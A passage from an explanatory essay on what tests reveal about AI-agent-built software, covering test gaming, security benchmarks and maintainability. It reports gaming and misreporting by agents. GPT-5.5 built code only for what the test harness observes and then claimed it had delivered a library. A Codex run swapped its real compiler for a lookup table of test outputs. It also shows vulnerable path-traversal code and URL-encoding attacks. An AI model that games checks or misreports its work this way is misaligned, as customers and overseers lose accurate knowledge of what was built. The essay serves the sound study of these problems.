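A test with the right file name would reveal this last difference, because it is one of behaviour. More tests of the output would not reveal the differences in speed and readability, because the two programs could print the same text for every harmless input and still differ in both. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that ProgramBench doesn't measure speed, memory use or disk space, and that a copy could pass while being "orders of magnitude slower" than the original.

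Shafique and colleagues found that the agents' version of ptx, which indexes the words in a text, took about ten minutes on a 100 MB file that the human-written version processed in 15 seconds. On a text without line breaks, the agents' version's running time grew with the square of the file's length, and a 2.6 MB file took more than ten minutes.

Sameni's seven versions of WFDB also differ widely in speed and memory use, although their output matches. Reading an hour-long heart recording takes 3.8 milliseconds in Rust and 67.3 in R, and memory use ranges from 13 MB in Rust to 311 MB in Julia. Much of the difference is due to the programming language, but some is due to design. The C++ version takes 6.0 milliseconds when it reads the recording in large blocks and 23.9 when it reads one moment at a time, as the original does.

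### Mistakes in the reference program

A reproduction benchmark treats every difference from the original as the copy's mistake. Yang and colleagues chose this rule because they found it too subjective to decide case by case which behaviour was meaningful and which was accidental. But the rule can reward strange results. Egashira and colleagues found 20 programs for which the specification they had derived from the tests gave the exact place in the source code where the original reported an error, so a faithful copy would have to print a line number from the original's code.

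The original WFDB software has a more harmful bug. Researchers use it to label events in a recording, such as heartbeats, and it can lose some labels without warning. If a program writes labels for times 5, 0 and 3, in that order, the original saves only the first. A copy that saved all three would be better for anyone training a heartbeat detector, but it would fail a test based on the original's output.

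Sameni therefore corrected a copy of the C code and used it to produce the expected results. The seven new versions also have a "legacy" mode that reproduces the old behaviour, including its mistakes. Sameni checked this mode with a separate set of 877 tests. In 20 of the main tests, the C programs crashed or gave results that depended on the machine, so Sameni had to define the expected results.

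Having seven versions also made the original's mistakes easier to find. When only some versions disagreed with the C programs, the error was in the new code, but when all seven agreed with each other and not with the C programs, the error was in the original. A benchmark that compares one copy with one original can't show which of them is wrong. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for testing computer hardware, describes the same limitation in that field, where a faulty reference can cause false alarms or hide real bugs.

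An agent that reproduces a program's results doesn't necessarily repeat all of the program's mistakes. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes a serious memory error in FFmpeg's decoder for one audio format. An agent that rebuilt the decoder without seeing the code would have no reason to repeat that error. It would be more likely to reproduce mistakes in the decoder's results, because it copies those results.

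### Whether the original still meets its users' needs

A program that was correct when it was written can be wrong for later users. If a recording doesn't state how many measurements it contains per second, the original WFDB software assumes 250. That was the rate of an important early database, but modern recordings range from a few measurements per second to tens of thousands. If a recording has 500 per second but doesn't state this, the software treats each second of data as two seconds, so a heart rate of 80 beats per minute appears as 40, without any warning.

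A copy that makes the same assumption passes the test. Sameni decided that the new versions should instead require the rate when someone creates a recording. Seeing that this was the better choice took someone who knew how researchers use the software today, because the old output could not have shown it.

Asking another AI system to review the code doesn't reliably reveal such mistakes. In one of Zietsman's experiments, four models reviewed short functions that broke profession-specific rules, without being given those rules. One function broke a rule about which hospital diagnosis codes can be listed first, and the models missed this in all 20 reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also presented an incorrect rule for aircraft fuel reserves as the official one. The experiment was small and used planted errors, and newer models may have learned these rules. But no model can check code against a rule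 that exists only in the electrical firm owner's head, such as the one about her largest client.

### What a full pass does show

Passing every test is better evidence about the agent than about the product. Yang and colleagues didn't time anyone, but they estimate that an average ProgramBench task could take a person or a team days, weeks or even months. The agent has to work out what the program does, design a new version, and make hundreds of details work together without seeing the tests. Small errors add up quickly over hundreds of tests, so an agent is unlikely to pass them all on a large program by luck. Unless the agent remembered the original code or cheated, such a result is strong evidence of sustained engineering skill.

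There is also no reason to assume that programs written by agents are less reliable than those written by people. Shafique and colleagues ran both versions of their ten utilities on many random and deliberately altered inputs, looking for crashes and endless or extremely long runs. They found 19 distinct failures in the human-written versions and five in the agents' versions. That difference is hard to dismiss, although the agents' versions had been through many rounds of review and repair, and some avoided failures by doing less. For example, their version of the file-transfer program tnftp avoids one crash because it ignores the user's language settings, but it also silently drops typed letters such as "ü".

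One failure on a sound test proves that a copy differs from the original, but passing every test doesn't prove that the copy is exact. Every exact copy passes all the tests, and some inexact copies do too. The benchmark's share of full passes is therefore an upper bound on the share of exact copies, although Yang and colleagues describe their evaluation as a "lower bound" on correctness.

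## When agents build for the tests

If an agent can't see the grading tests, they only measure the program it hands in. If it can run them while it works, it can use the results to decide what to fix next and when to stop, so it has less reason to do anything the tests don't check, even if the customer asked for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target.

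MirrorCode lets agents run about two-thirds of its tests, but those tests run the same program the agent has to deliver. In other projects, the tests run something other than what the customer asked for.

### The unused library

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes such a case from an experiment at Microsoft. GitHub Copilot's command-line coding agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, had to rebuild a data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI collection in the web framework Angular. The original table was about 5,800 lines of code written for React, another web framework. The agents could read this code, whereas agents in ProgramBench have to discover a program's behaviour by experiment.

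The instructions called for a library, a set of components that other developers can build into their own applications, and ruled out "monolithic demos". The grade came from 222 tests that open the table in a browser and click, drag and type as a user would. A browser can't display a library by itself, so the tests need a demonstration page that uses it. The tests can't detect whether that page calls the library's sorting code or contains its own.

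Each agent made three attempts under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests, and the researchers ran them afterwards. In the second, it could run the tests at any time and see the names of those that passed, but not their code. The researchers told it to use the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, they removed this warning and some other guidance, and told the agent to finish when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

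Without access, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests once the researchers wrote demonstration pages for them. The agents had checked their work with unit tests, which test small pieces of code separately and missed much of the clicking and dragging. In one run, Claude considered a fuller browser test but decided against it.

With access, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The researchers then read the code for four subsystems: selecting rows, sorting them, resizing columns and moving around the table with the keyboard. In seven of the 12 runs, the demonstration page contained its own version of at least one of these subsystems and bypassed the library.

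| Agent and condition | Tests passed in each run, out of 222 | Subsystems bypassed in each run, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no access | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, access with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, access without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5, no access | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5, access with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
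| GPT-5.5, access without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Of the 20 bypassed subsystems, the library had its own version of 12 that the page never called, and it had no working code for the other eight. In the most extreme run, GPT-5.5 put everything into one 1,758-line file and delivered no library, yet it scored 221.

In another run, GPT-5.5 wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" (the harness is the testing software). In its closing message, it said it had finished a component library. The library could draw the table, but the code for sorting, selecting and resizing was all in the demonstration page. A customer relying on the message and the score would have had no reason to suspect this.

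### Switching off the library

Ma and colleagues confirmed their reading of the code with an ablation, which means disabling part of a system to see what depends on it. They compared the libraries from two runs that had each passed all 29 tests of column resizing. In both libraries, they replaced the function for setting a column's width with one that did nothing.

In the Claude run, 12 of the 29 tests then failed, because the page relied on the library to resize its columns. In the GPT-5.5 run, all 29 still passed, because the page used its own copy of the resizing code. Anyone who installed that library would be using resizing code that the tests never ran, so the score of 29 out of 29 doesn't show whether that code works.

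The researchers did the same for the other 11 library subsystems that the page didn't use, and no test result changed. They also disabled keyboard navigation in two runs where the page used the library. In those runs, 15 and 7 of the 34 navigation tests stopped passing, so the method can detect code that affects test results.

Some runs that kept the library in use still omitted unit tests and the file that Angular developers need to publish a library. All six Claude runs with access to the supplied tests omitted both, while the three without access each included the publishing file and 10 or 11 files of unit tests. The publishing file may be missing partly because the agents chose different build tools, but they apparently skipped unit tests because they already had 222 supplied tests, which each run executed between 35 and 114 times.

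### Limits of the experiment

The experiment covers one task, one coding product and two models, with three runs for each combination. Claude bypassed the library only when the warning was absent, while GPT-5.5 bypassed it in two of three runs despite the warning. Three runs are too few to show that the warning helped Claude, and other instructions changed at the same time.

GPT-5.5's third run with the warning is the exception in the table. The agent looked at the help text for the testing tool but never ran the tests. It finished in about nine minutes with a genuine library that passed 161 tests, much like the runs without access to them. Ma and colleagues conclude that using the tests, not just having access to them, triggers the change.

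Part of the effect may instead come from having to build a demonstration page. That run didn't produce one, and the runs without access didn't produce one that the tests could use. One of them did leave arrow-key navigation out of its library, but without such a page an agent has nowhere to put a second version that would pass the tests. Requiring an agent to build a page but giving it no tests would separate the two explanations.

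The researchers could also have supplied the page themselves, so that only the library's code could pass the tests. They did this afterwards for the libraries that came without one, but each library had its own names and structure, and some needed more than 300 lines of connecting code. Supplying a single page in advance would mean prescribing more of the library's design, and ProgramBench tested only finished programs to avoid this.

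Other agents have also made tests pass without the code the tests were supposed to involve. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents on setting up software that needed a package they had no legitimate way to get. Most wrote a stand-in for the package, and the tests passed. But those tasks were impossible by design, whereas the agents at Microsoft could have connected the page to the library, as several did.

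The models in both studies are no longer the newest, and behaviour can change quickly between versions. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for deliberate gaming among tasks that agents had passed on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to existing code. The rate of gaming fell from 73% for Claude Fable 5 to 11% for Fable 5.1, and from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. But much of that gaming was looking up the solution, so the decline doesn't show that newer models are less likely to bypass a library.

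### SpecBench and the gap between two sets of tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's results on visible and held-out tests can differ. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, which took the designers about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

For each task, the agent receives a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. An average of 93 held-out tests then combine those features, as real users would. The specification warns the agent that the software must handle such combinations, and the designers' own version passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the gap as

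Δ = s_visible − s_held-out,

where each s is the share of that set of tests that the program passes. One agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, so

Δ = 100 − 35 = 65 percentage points.

The visible tests for this task covered joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, each in a separate query. The agent wrote separate code for each operation, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. Joining and grouping each worked alone, but a query failed when it joined employees to their departments and then grouped them by a column from the joined table.

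The gap tends to be larger for larger programs. *SpecBench* reports in its summary that the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Its detailed analysis gives 27 points, and that figure is for the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. If that gap were 20 points for programs of 5,000 lines, it would be about 47 points for programs of 50,000. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

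Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of possible interactions between features, which grows much faster than the number of visible tests. But the number of visible tests hardly grows at all, averaging 53 for tasks under 10,000 lines and 54 for those over 25,000, so each test has to cover almost nine times as much code in the larger tasks. The trend could reflect this thinner coverage as much as any difficulty agents have with long projects.

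Adding visible tests that combine features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on a task to build a C compiler and barely changed it on several other tasks. An agent can learn from the extra tests what it has overlooked, but some combinations may be too hard for it.

### The compiler that looked up its answers

In one run of the C compiler task, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler, ran them and stored their output in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" matched each test program to its stored output and produced instructions to print it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

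Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software that managed the run kept whichever version had the highest visible score, so it discarded the real compiler and kept the agent's fake one, the lookup table. A person who compared the two versions only by their visible test results would have made the same choice.

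### What the gap measures

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", but they found few deliberate exploits, such as the lookup table, when they inspected the programs. More often, the programs had features that didn't work together, or mishandled unusual cases. An honest programmer in a hurry could make the same mistakes, and tests that combine features are harder to pass anyway. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, reports a similar pattern. The gap was much larger in runs that a judge labelled as gaming, but most runs did at least slightly worse on the held-out data.

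A program can score lower on held-out tests than on visible ones even when nobody built it for the visible tests. A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests for the C task and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points, although nobody had used either set to develop it. In most of the failures, the compiler accepted invalid C programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. Its developers had relied on a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs, all of them valid. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but it is more natural to call it incomplete testing.

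A small gap can also be misleading, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. Some of the compilers in the study had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all, so the gap is informative only alongside the held-out score.

Capable agents don't always do worse on hidden tests than on visible ones. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. Each had ten precisely written requirements. In all 15 runs, the final program passed every visible and hidden test. In a pilot with shorter tasks, the only gap came from hidden tests that required something the specification had left open, so the tests were at fault. The services were much smaller than most SpecBench tasks and the model was newer, so these results are compatible with SpecBench's.

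When an agent builds a new product, the tests it can see are often ones it wrote itself. *FeatureArc* (2026) asked agents to add features in stages and found that, of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 52.7% also passed the hidden tests for the requested feature.

### Which failures held-out tests catch

Discussions of these results often merge three different failures: memorising answers, overfitting to the visible tests, and leaving out what the customer asked for. For example, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses "visible-test overfitting" both for code that checks for the name of a test file and for code that an agent has merely shaped around the visible cases. To see why the differences matter, suppose the owner of the electrical firm gives the agent some tests for the reminder service, and one expects a polite email about invoice 101, which is ten days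 late.

An agent that memorises answers would write a program that stores that email and sends it whenever it is given invoice 101. The program has no rule for deciding who should get a reminder, so it will fail almost any held-out test with a different invoice. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 145 clearly stated programming problems and held out up to ten tests for each. Only four solutions contained hard-coded answers, and none passed all the tests.

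An agent that overfits to the visible tests writes real rules, but they work only in the kinds of situation those tests contain. For example, if every customer in the tests has one invoice, the program might stop all reminders as soon as a customer pays anything. A customer with five open invoices could then pay one and get no reminders about the other four. Held-out tests reveal this error only if they include a customer with several open invoices, which is unlikely if the designers hold out a random share of the same collection.

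Gabor and colleagues held out tests at random, and three of Claude Code's solutions passed all the held-out tests with shortcuts that worked for the test inputs but didn't solve the problem in general. But a few solutions that took no shortcuts failed a held-out test because they were slow or missed an unusual case. SpecBench is more likely to catch overfitting because its held-out tests differ in kind from the visible ones, though a failure could still be due to either a shortcut or a mistake.

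Leaving out something the customer asked for is harder to detect. Suppose the owner wants the reminder rules in a separate library so that her bookkeeping software can use them too. The agent writes correct rules into the reminder service's web page but leaves the library empty. Every held-out test that uses the web page will still pass. The same thing happened at Microsoft, where the agents never saw the code of the 222 tests and had no stored answers. More tests of the same demonstration page could have found errors in the table, but not the missing library.

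*Zero2Repo* (2026) checks its tests by replacing a working solution with an empty or hollow one and confirming that the replacement fails. This would expose tests that pass when the agent has delivered nothing, but GPT-5.5's demonstration pages were not empty or hollow, so a test could pass this check and still accept them. To reject them, a test has to run the part that the customer asked for. For the owner's library, the test could be a ten-line program that imports the library and uses it to list the invoices due for a reminder.

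## Security

A ten-line program can check that the owner's library lists the right invoices, but not that the library is safe to expose to strangers. Security concerns what happens when somebody deliberately misuses a program, so it depends on who might do that and how. A threat model is a description of what an attacker can do and what the program must prevent. For the reminder service, it might be that customers can follow and edit the links in their emails, but must never see each other's invoices. A stricter model might include a former employee who still knows the office password.

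Let A be the set of all inputs that the attacker can send, including any sequence or timing of requests, and let B be the set of outcomes that the threat model forbids. A program P is secure under that model if

P(x) ∉ B for every x in A.

A program is insecure if even one input leads to a forbidden outcome, including an input that no ordinary user would send. A flaw that allows this is called a vulnerability. Passing tests recorded from normal use is therefore weak evidence that a program has no vulnerabilities.

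### A file server that matches on every tested path

Suppose the electrical firm already has a small program from which customers download their invoices, and an agent has to reproduce it. The original contains this function:

```python
import os

FOLDER = "/srv/invoices"

def read_invoice(name):
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(FOLDER, name))
    if not path.startswith(FOLDER + "/"):
        raise PermissionError
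    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

The function joins the requested name to the folder, and `realpath` finds the file this path refers to. The `if` statement then rejects any file outside the folder. The agent's copy is the same but without the `if` statement and the line below it.

The links in the firm's emails contain names such as `101.pdf`, and both versions return the same file for these names. But a customer can edit the link to request `../payroll/2026.csv`, an attack known as path traversal. The two dots mean "go up one folder", so this name refers to `/srv/payroll/2026.csv`. The original refuses the request, while the copy sends the customer the firm's payroll. If the designers recorded their tests from ordinary downloads, no test would contain the two dots, whether they recorded for one year or ten.

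A designer who thinks of the attack can run the original on that path and add its refusal to the tests. An agent that writes tests to cover every line of the original might also find the refusal, because it is on its own line. But a copy could pass this new test by rejecting any name that contains two dots. A request for `/srv/payroll/2026.csv` would still return the payroll, because Python's `join` drops the folder when the name starts with a slash. To rule out every such request, someone has to examine the code and show that it can't open a file without a sound check.

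### Old flaws, new flaws and lost protections

The original had a protection, the `if` statement, that the copy lacks. If the original had lacked this check too, a faithful copy would have the same flaw and still get a full pass. Agents may also pick up flaws from other code they read. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) examines how insecure code in a project affects the security of what agents add to it. A rewrite can also introduce new flaws because its parts fit together differently.

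Cloudflare's vinext, a reimplementation of the popular website-building framework Next.js, introduced new security flaws and lost protections that the original had. Vercel, which competes with Cloudflare in website hosting, maintains Next.js. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes directing Claude to write almost all of vinext in February 2026, for about $1,100 in tokens.

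The project had more than 1,700 code tests and 380 browser tests, some taken directly from Next.js. If Claude's code passed the tests, Faulkner merged it. AI agents reviewed the changes, and he regularly redirected Claude. He called the result experimental and advised caution, but reported that a US government site, CIO.gov, was already running it in production on a beta version.

Within days, outsiders reported vulnerabilities. Guillermo Rauch (@rauchg), the head of Vercel, posted that his company had found seven, two of them critical, and had disclosed them to Cloudflare. Vercel had an interest in making a competitor's copy look unsafe. But *vinext* (2026), an audit by the security company Hacktron, lists 24 findings, some of which Vercel had found independently. Hacktron's AI system produced 45 findings overnight, and an employee removed the minor ones and the false alarms. The system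 rated four of the remaining findings critical and seven high, though many share a cause and Hacktron warns that such ratings are often wrong. Hacktron also has something to sell, but it published commands for reproducing several of the attacks.

The worst flaw, which was new, occurred on Cloudflare's hosting service, where vinext stored each visitor's request details in a place shared by all requests. If two people used a site at the same moment, one could receive the other's login cookie and private data. The tests sent one request at a time, so they never triggered this flaw.

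Another new flaw involved web addresses, in which a code can replace a character. For example, `%61` stands for "a" and `%25` for "%". Next.js decodes each address once. vinext decoded it twice and ran the website's login check in between:

`/%2561dmin` → `/%61dmin` → `/admin`

The login check matched addresses that start with `/admin`. The address was only half-decoded when the check ran, so it didn't match and the request went through. The second decoding then led to the protected page. Hacktron notes that the code at each stage was correct, but the stages interpreted the address differently.

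vinext also lost a protection in its cache, which stores responses so that it can reuse them. Next.js doesn't share a stored response if the request contained login details. According to Hacktron, this rule appeared in neither the documentation nor the tests. vinext's cache took no account of who was asking, so the first customer to request a profile page could have their profile sent to everyone who requested it afterwards.

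Next.js runs a site's login check on every address unless the developer limits it, but vinext skipped the check for addresses under `/api`, where programs request data. The loss of this second protection should have been easier to catch, because an ordinary test that requested private data without logging in would have revealed it.

Cloudflare began fixing the vulnerabilities after Vercel's report. Hacktron says it received no acknowledgement of its reports on GitHub or the reporting site HackerOne, but says Cloudflare fixed the issues.

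### Benchmarks that grade function and security separately

Several benchmarks try to measure how often agents write insecure code by running two sets of tests, one to check whether the program works and another to attack it. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares its own benchmark, LSCBench, with eight earlier ones. One of the eight, BaxBench (2025), has 392 tasks in which a model writes the server side of a web application from scratch. Expert-designed attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs.

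SusVibes followed in December 2025. For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked in open-source Python projects for features that were first written with a security flaw and later fixed. They removed each feature and had an agent reimplement it from a description of what it should do. The 186 tasks use the projects' own tests, including those added with the security fix. The researchers revised these tests if they required one particular solution. Claude Sonnet 4 produced working solutions to the most tasks, 57.0%, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure.

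In one task, the agent wrote the function that checks passwords in Django, a web framework. The secure version does extra work when an account has no usable password, so that every failed login takes about the same time. The agent's version returned the right answer immediately in that case, so an attacker could time the responses to learn which usernames exist.

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, runs an extended version of SusVibes with 200 tasks. It instructs agents to follow good security practice and removes solutions that an agent looked up or remembered. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* lists results from February to May 2026, with a top security score of 24.0%. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports 37.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 36.9% for Fable 5.1, which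 differs too little from the first post's figure to matter here.

LSCBench covers more languages and larger pieces of code. Its 150 vulnerabilities come from open-source projects and from Java code at the companies of five security experts. Each vulnerability has three tasks, for a total of 450, in which the agent has to write the affected functions, whole files or a larger part of the project. The task descriptions never mention security. Wu and colleagues checked that the vulnerable version passes the functional tests but fails the security tests, and that the repaired version passes both.

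| Benchmark and agent | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working solutions that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Endor Labs, Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| Endor Labs, GPT-5.5 with Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Endor Labs, GPT-6 Astra with Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Endor Labs, Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
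| LSCBench, Claude Fable 5 with Claude Code | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
| LSCBench, GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| LSCBench, Kimi K3 with Claude Code | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% |

In the Endor Labs results, the share of working solutions that were insecure fell from 86% to 57% on the same kind of task. These percentages don't apply to ordinary code, because the designers chose features that somebody had already written insecurely, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder ones among the open-source vulnerabilities. However, a solution counts as secure if it resists attacks on one known weakness, and it may have others that nobody tested.

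### Which flaws agents avoid

On LSCBench, the six agents did best at memory safety, which mostly means not reading or writing outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. In these tasks, 34.3% of attempts produced code that both worked and was secure. In path traversal tasks, 88.0% of attempts produced code that worked, but 23.1% produced code that both worked and was secure. For flaws that reveal private information, 0.7% of attempts did both.

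Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in what each defence requires. A careful programmer checks whether a list is empty before reading its first item, even if nobody has mentioned security. But the code doesn't show which customers may see a given invoice. Somebody has to decide that, and the descriptions in LSCBench don't include such decisions.

One task closely resembles the firm's file server. In LocalAI, a program for running AI models, agents had to write a function that fetches files from user-supplied addresses. The original function, since repaired, checks that a local file is inside the models folder. All six agents left out this check. GPT-5.6 Sol's version passed all 12 functional tests but failed all 11 security tests, including one that requested the system's list of user accounts. The agent had tested its code only with files inside the models folder.

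Kimi K3 also missed a security flaw while rebuilding a tool that imports settings. Its program would run commands hidden in a malicious file. Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks of its own and found and fixed an error in how the program handled damaged files, but it never tried a malicious one.

Wu and colleagues' security experts read 20 failed attempts by each model and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. In a reproduction benchmark, an agent that remembers the source code could likewise repeat a flaw that it would never have discovered by running the program.

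### Safer languages

A rewrite can also remove flaws. In C and C++, a program may write past the end of a list or use memory it has already released, and attackers can sometimes exploit these errors to take control of the computer. Languages such as Python, Go and Rust prevent most of them. An agent that rebuilds a C program in Python therefore avoids most of these vulnerabilities in its own code, even if it knows nothing about them. For a program like FFmpeg, which processes files from strangers, this benefit could outweigh all the flaws the rewrite introduces.

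How much a memory-safe language helps depends on the program. The file server above is written in Python, which protects memory, but the customer could still read the payroll. vinext is written in TypeScript, which also protects memory, yet visitors could receive each other's login cookies. Only 24 of LSCBench's 150 vulnerabilities concern memory safety. A new business application would rarely be written in C anyway, and a memory-safe language prevents few of its likely flaws.

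The choice of framework may help more. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two agents build the same web application, with logins, file uploads and search, and left the security settings up to the agents. They ran 33 attacks on the results of 12 sessions and concluded that the main scores mostly reflected the framework. The study is small, but it suggests that an agent's code can be safer when the framework has safe defaults.

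### AI reviewers

Models can also find vulnerabilities quickly, as Hacktron's audit of vinext shows. Asking for secure code helps too. Wu and colleagues reran LSCBench with one extra sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its functional score hardly changed. Two other models gained about 16 points each, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only one. So part of the problem is that agents can write more secure code but often don't unless asked.

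Trying a second model might produce a secure solution where the first did not. For 198 of the 450 tasks, at least one of the six models produced a secure solution, compared with 113 for the best single model. This is a best case, because a team using all six would still have to recognise the secure solution. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that each verified secure solution from Fable 5.1 cost about $10 to generate, but finding the secure ones would have taken about $7,800 of human review. Haynes works for Endor Labs, which sells an alternative to such reviews.

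Newer models can sometimes work out an unstated rule. In Home Assistant, which controls household devices, the original programmers let anyone on the network read the error log, which could contain private data. Fable 5.1 noticed that the usual way of serving a file skipped the login check, and put the log behind a login. No other agent on Endor Labs' list had done this. But on LSCBench, even the reminder about security barely improved results for flaws that reveal private information. A reviewer can't tell whether the firm's bookkeeper should see the payroll unless the owner has said so.

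### Comparison with human programmers

People write insecure code too. All the flaws in SusVibes were originally human mistakes, and Next.js still has vulnerabilities after years of use. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) announced fixes in May for several, including login check bypasses and cache problems, much like those in vinext. Hacktron considers first versions written by people as fragile as those written by AI.

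But a business choosing between Next.js and vinext in February 2026 was comparing a new program with one that attackers and researchers had been examining for years. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* describes how the company paid 116 researchers to look for ways around its firewall after the disclosure of one serious flaw, and updated the firewall 20 times in 48 hours. A mature program contains the results of many such efforts, while a copy built from its documentation and tests gets only the protections recorded in them.

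None of these benchmarks shows whether agents write less secure code than people do. SusVibes can't provide a human failure rate because it includes only features that people had got wrong. Shafique and colleagues compared agent-written Linux utilities with human-written versions and found fewer crashes and endless runs in the agents' code, but they didn't test whether an attacker could read private files or get past a login. A fair comparison would give professional programmers the same descriptions, without mentioning security, and run the same hidden attacks on their code.

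## Maintainability of the delivered code

A program can work and resist attack when an agent delivers it and still be expensive to change a year later. The owner of the electrical firm will want text messages as well as emails, and a person or another agent will have to add them to the first agent's code. Maintainability is the expected cost and risk of such changes. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition from ISO 25010, an international standard for software quality, which defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently people can modify a product to improve it, correct it or adapt it to new needs.

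The word "expected" has its mathematical sense here, because nobody knows at delivery which changes will come. Suppose that change i has probability pᵢ and takes hᵢ hours, and that it has a probability rᵢ of causing a regression that costs Lᵢ hours to put right. The expected cost is then

Σ pᵢ (hᵢ + rᵢ Lᵢ).

Imagine two versions of the reminder service. In the first, all three reminder emails go through one function that sends messages. In the second, the agent has written the sending code three times, once for each email. Adding text messages might take three hours in the first version, with a 5% chance of a regression. In the second it might take six hours, with a 25% chance, because a developer could update two copies and forget the third. If a regression costs 20 hours, the change costs

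3 + 0.05 × 20 = 4 hours in the first version and
6 + 0.25 × 20 = 11 hours in the second.

If there is an even chance that the owner ever asks for text messages, the repeated code adds 3.5 hours of work on average. But if she asks for the third reminder to be sent by registered post, the second version may be easier to change because its code for that reminder is already separate.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has the real ones when a program is delivered. Researchers therefore use proxies that they can measure immediately and hope are related to the later cost.

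### What the proxies count

The simplest proxies are file size and function size. A long function takes longer to read, but splitting it into ten short ones can make the reader jump between ten places. Duplicated code is another common proxy, since a developer who changes one copy has to find the others. But some repetition is coincidental. If the firm waits seven days before the first reminder and seven days between reminders, a programmer could merge the two numbers into one setting. That would reduce repetition, but the owner could no longer change one delay without the other.

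Complexity scores count the routes through a piece of code. The best known, cyclomatic complexity, is the number of decision points plus one, so a function with three `if` statements scores 4. The score does not always match how hard the code is to understand, since an easy-to-follow list of twenty cases scores about 21 and an obscure formula without decisions scores 1.

CodeHealth combines more than 25 warning signs in code, known as code smells, into a score from 1 to 10. It is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works, and his earlier research linked low scores to higher maintenance costs and more defects. A project's score is an average over its files, weighted by their size, so adding clean code raises it even if nobody needs that code. One participant in Borg and colleagues' experiment used AI tools to add 10,788 lines to a program of about 2,500. Roughly 90% of the new lines were comments,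 tests and a library for styling web pages. The resulting program had the second-highest score in its group, but the next developer had about five times as much code to maintain.

Experienced reviewers can consider things that no formula covers, such as whether a change suits the project's plans. Their opinion is still a prediction of how much work the code will take to maintain, and reviewers often disagree.

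### The structure of agents' code on ProgramBench

Yang and colleagues compared the code that agents wrote for ProgramBench with the original source code. They included only agent-written programs that passed at least 75% of the tests, so that each did roughly what the original did. This left 207 runs, covering 88 tasks and all nine models.

The agents' programs had a median of 1,173 lines, against 3,068 for the originals, and 85% of them were shorter than the program they copied. They had a median of 3 code files against 15, and most kept everything in one folder or close to it. The researchers also counted functions for four of the models:

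| Model | Median number of functions, agent and original | Average function length in lines, agent and original |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39 and 133 | 29 and 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 and 182 | 35 and 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 and 63 | 42 and 26 |
| GPT 5.4 | 9 and 88 | 26 and 24 |

The figures for the originals differ between rows because each model reached the 75% mark on different tasks. The agents wrote 10% to 29% as many functions as the original programmers, and the agents' functions were longer.

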